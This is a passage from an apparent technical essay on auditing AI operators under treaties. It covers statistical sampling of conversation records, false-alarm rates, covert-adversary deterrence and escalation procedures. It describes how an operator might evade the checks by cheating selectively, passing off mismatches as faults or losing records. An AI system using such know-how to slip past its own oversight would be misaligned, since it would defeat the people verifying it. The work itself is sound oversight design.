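Some honest records will fail too, and the verifier needs to know how many to expect. Liu saw no alarms in 112 honest runs, but at 95 per cent confidence the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6 per cent, because a test with that rate would produce no alarms in 112 runs about 5 per cent of the time ($(1-0.026)^{112} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, 299 checks of an honest operator would produce about 8 false alarms on average. If 1 per cent of the records were false and the test caught them all, only about 3 of 11 alarms would come from false records.

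This calculation treats the 112 runs as independent, but they came in groups of four text positions that shared a number format, processor code and random seeds. Liu measured the correlation between scores within a group for 16 of the groups and found it was 0.88, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. If each of the 28 groups counts as a single trial, the upper limit rises from 2.6 to about 10 per cent, or 30 alarms in 299 checks.

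A hundred tokens that the verifier samples from one conversation share a machine, a software version and a prompt, so they are closer to one independent check than to a hundred. The verifier should pick whole conversations at random and use the tokens in each one to make that check more reliable.

Alarms also tend to cluster within a session. In a simulation by Liu, each position had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the verifier opened four positions per session. At least one alarm occurred in 1.9 per cent of honest sessions when the positions were correlated, compared with 3.9 per cent when they were independent. Four failures in one session are therefore much weaker evidence than four failures in different sessions.

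A second, stricter test on flagged records can remove most false alarms. This could be an exact rerun on the operator's type of GPU, with the logged batch sizes. Suppose the first test flags 2.6 per cent of honest records and the second confirms a mismatch in 0.1 per cent of those. If every record is honest, about one in 130 audits of 299 records would then confirm a false mismatch.

The verifier has to measure that 0.1 per cent rate on honest records that failed the first test, because both tests may fail for the same reason, such as a wrong software version in the log. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the verifier needs 2,995 such records, with the stricter test confirming a mismatch in none of them. If 2.6 per cent of honest records fail the first test, collecting that many takes about 113,000 honest runs. The stricter test will also clear some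 false records. If it confirms only 90 per cent of false records, the verifier needs 332 checks instead of 299.

If an audit has a 5 per cent chance of falsely accusing an honest operator, running it every day will produce a false accusation about every 20 days. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with providers that misreport how many tokens they charge for, uses a running score instead. The auditor updates the score after each query and flags the provider only if the score passes 20. This keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest provider below 5 per cent, however long the audit runs.

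### An operator that cheats only if it can hide it

Detection after the fact deters only an operator that has something to lose. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, formally defines a *covert adversary*, which is willing to break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. Cryptographers had mostly studied parties that follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, and parties that will do anything. Aumann and Lindell think the new definition fits many participants in business, politics and diplomacy.

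They call a protocol's guaranteed chance of detecting cheating its *deterrence factor*. One of their protocols resembles the weapons inspector's choice among ten units. One party prepares ten encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens nine at random and uses the tenth. A party that rigs one copy has a 9 in 10 chance of being caught.

Aumann and Lindell also require that a protocol practically never flag an honest party as cheating. Otherwise a party that did cheat could blame the result on a flaw in the protocol.

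Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $F$ the cost to the operator of getting caught and $g$ its gain from cheating, deterrence requires

$$pF > g.$$

Suppose a fraud would earn the operator $10 million. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed about $10.5 million. If the law caps fines at $1 million and customers don't care, even certain detection won't deter the operator.

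If one record in a log of a million is false, 299 checks give a $p$ of 0.0003, so the penalty would have to exceed $33 billion. The operator can also wait to cheat until it is most profitable. Aumann and Lindell noticed this weakness in the simplest version of their definition, which lets an adversary see the other party's input before deciding whether to cheat. In their stronger versions, the adversary must decide first. Those versions don't fit an AI operator, which can always read the user's question before choosing a model.

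Deterrence also weakens if the operator can pass off a mismatch as a fault. If a regulator accepts that excuse nine times in ten, $d$ falls to a tenth of its value and the verifier needs 2,995 checks where 299 would have been enough. (An employee who swaps models in secret is a different problem, since the company's fine may not worry that person at all.)

Evidence that convinces outsiders makes the excuse harder to use. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that a party who detects cheating receives a certificate to show a judge, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. A signed record that fails an exact rerun could serve as such a certificate, though it would prove only that the record is wrong, not that the error was deliberate.

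### From a mismatch to a finding

A mismatch can come from fraud, a random memory error or a bug in the verifier's software. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, and recalls the overconfident claims about Iraqi weapons. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of error or malice, but leaves the details open. A workable version might go like this:

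1. The verifier repeats the test on another machine and also runs it on a few records known to be good, to rule out a fault in its own equipment.
2. It applies the stricter test, using the settings in the committed record. If the operator says that a setting is wrong, it must name the right one, and a rerun with that setting must match.
3. The verifier draws more records from the same machine, the same hours, the same software version and the same kind of question.
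4. The operator discloses its server logs, software changes and any raw internal states it still holds from those hours. An auditor with a duty of secrecy reads them on the operator's premises.
5. Inspectors visit, copy the weights from the machines' memory before anyone restarts them, and interview the people who had access.
6. Both sides record a finding of error, deceit or "unresolved". Unresolved cases count towards an agreed yearly limit, and exceeding it brings a penalty.

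Every step needs a deadline, and missing data must count as a failed check, as in Cankaya's design. Otherwise an operator could "lose" each false record the verifier picks. Aumann and Lindell consider a crashed computer a weak excuse, because an honest party can save everything to disk before each step. Similarly, an operator can keep two copies of its committed data.

Steps 3 to 5 should produce evidence about the cause:

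| Evidence | Suggests an error | Suggests deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Which records fail | those from one machine or software version, on every subject | those where a false record benefits the operator |
| When the failures start | after a logged software update | with no logged change |
| Wrong probe scores | some too high, some too low | nearly all in the operator's favour |
| The operator's explanation | a cause that others can reproduce | one that changes as new evidence appears |

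None of these is decisive alone. If errors in either direction are equally likely, ten wrong scores would all favour the operator by chance only once in 1,024 cases, but a bug can also push every score the same way.

Serious faults can happen without intent to deceive. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Many of those answers would probably have failed a seeded token check. Because the bug damaged Anthropic's own product, the failures would have suggested an error rather than deception, and a rerun that reproduced the bug could have confirmed it.

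A wrong seed in the log is harder to distinguish from the subscription fraud, because in both cases the recorded internal states match A but the words fail the seeded token check. An honest operator can clear itself by finding the seed under which A writes the whole answer. With a random wrong seed, roughly 80 per cent of tokens still match, so if matches are independent, a 300-token answer would match completely about once in $10^{29}$ attempts. The verifier can therefore safely accept a seed that reproduces the whole answer as evidence that the log was wrong.

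### A plan for a million conversations a day

Suppose an operator handles a million conversations a day and commits to each record as it sends the answer. The user's software chooses the seed and sends the verifier a hash of the answer it received. The verifier has the weights and a few GPUs of the same type as the operator's, in a guarded room on the operator's premises.

Each day the verifier checks 1,000 random conversations. It also checks every conversation, about 500 more, from a list of accounts where one false record could do great harm. The verifier draws up this list itself so the operator can't exclude an awkward conversation. Concentrating checks can work well when the verifier knows where fraud has to occur. Jin and colleagues found that checking only the inputs caught poisoned training data far more often than spreading the checks evenly, and with less work.

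Every check combines a rerun, the seeded token check and a comparison with the user's hash. Flagged records go to a second stage, an exact rerun. We assume that the two stages together detect 90 per cent of false records, and that the first stage flags 2.6 per cent of honest records, of which the second wrongly confirms 0.1 per cent as false.

| | Per day | Share of the service's computation |
|---|---|---|
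| First tests | 1,500 | 0.03 to 0.15% |
| Exact reruns of flagged records | about 40 | about 0.12% |
| Honest records wrongly confirmed | 0.04, or about one a month | |

The lower figure for the first tests assumes that reading a finished text is five times as fast as writing it. The higher figure assumes no saving, as with very long prompts and short answers. An exact rerun takes much more compute, because the verifier has to fill the rest of the batch with dummy requests to reproduce the rounding. The table assumes it takes 30 times as much compute as the original conversation. The total is still below 0.3 per cent, not counting storage, guards and staff.

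After 30 days the verifier has made 30,000 random checks. If every confirmed mismatch turned out to be an error rather than a falsification, it could report, "If the operator had falsified at least 0.011 per cent of this month's records, about 3,300 out of 30 million, we would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one. We had a 90 per cent chance of detecting each false record for the listed accounts."

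The report couldn't establish that the operator is 95 per cent likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on how likely fraud was before the check. Both statements apply only to frauds that the tests detect nine times in ten, and only to computation that left a record. The chance of detecting a single false record outside the listed accounts was 0.09 per cent.
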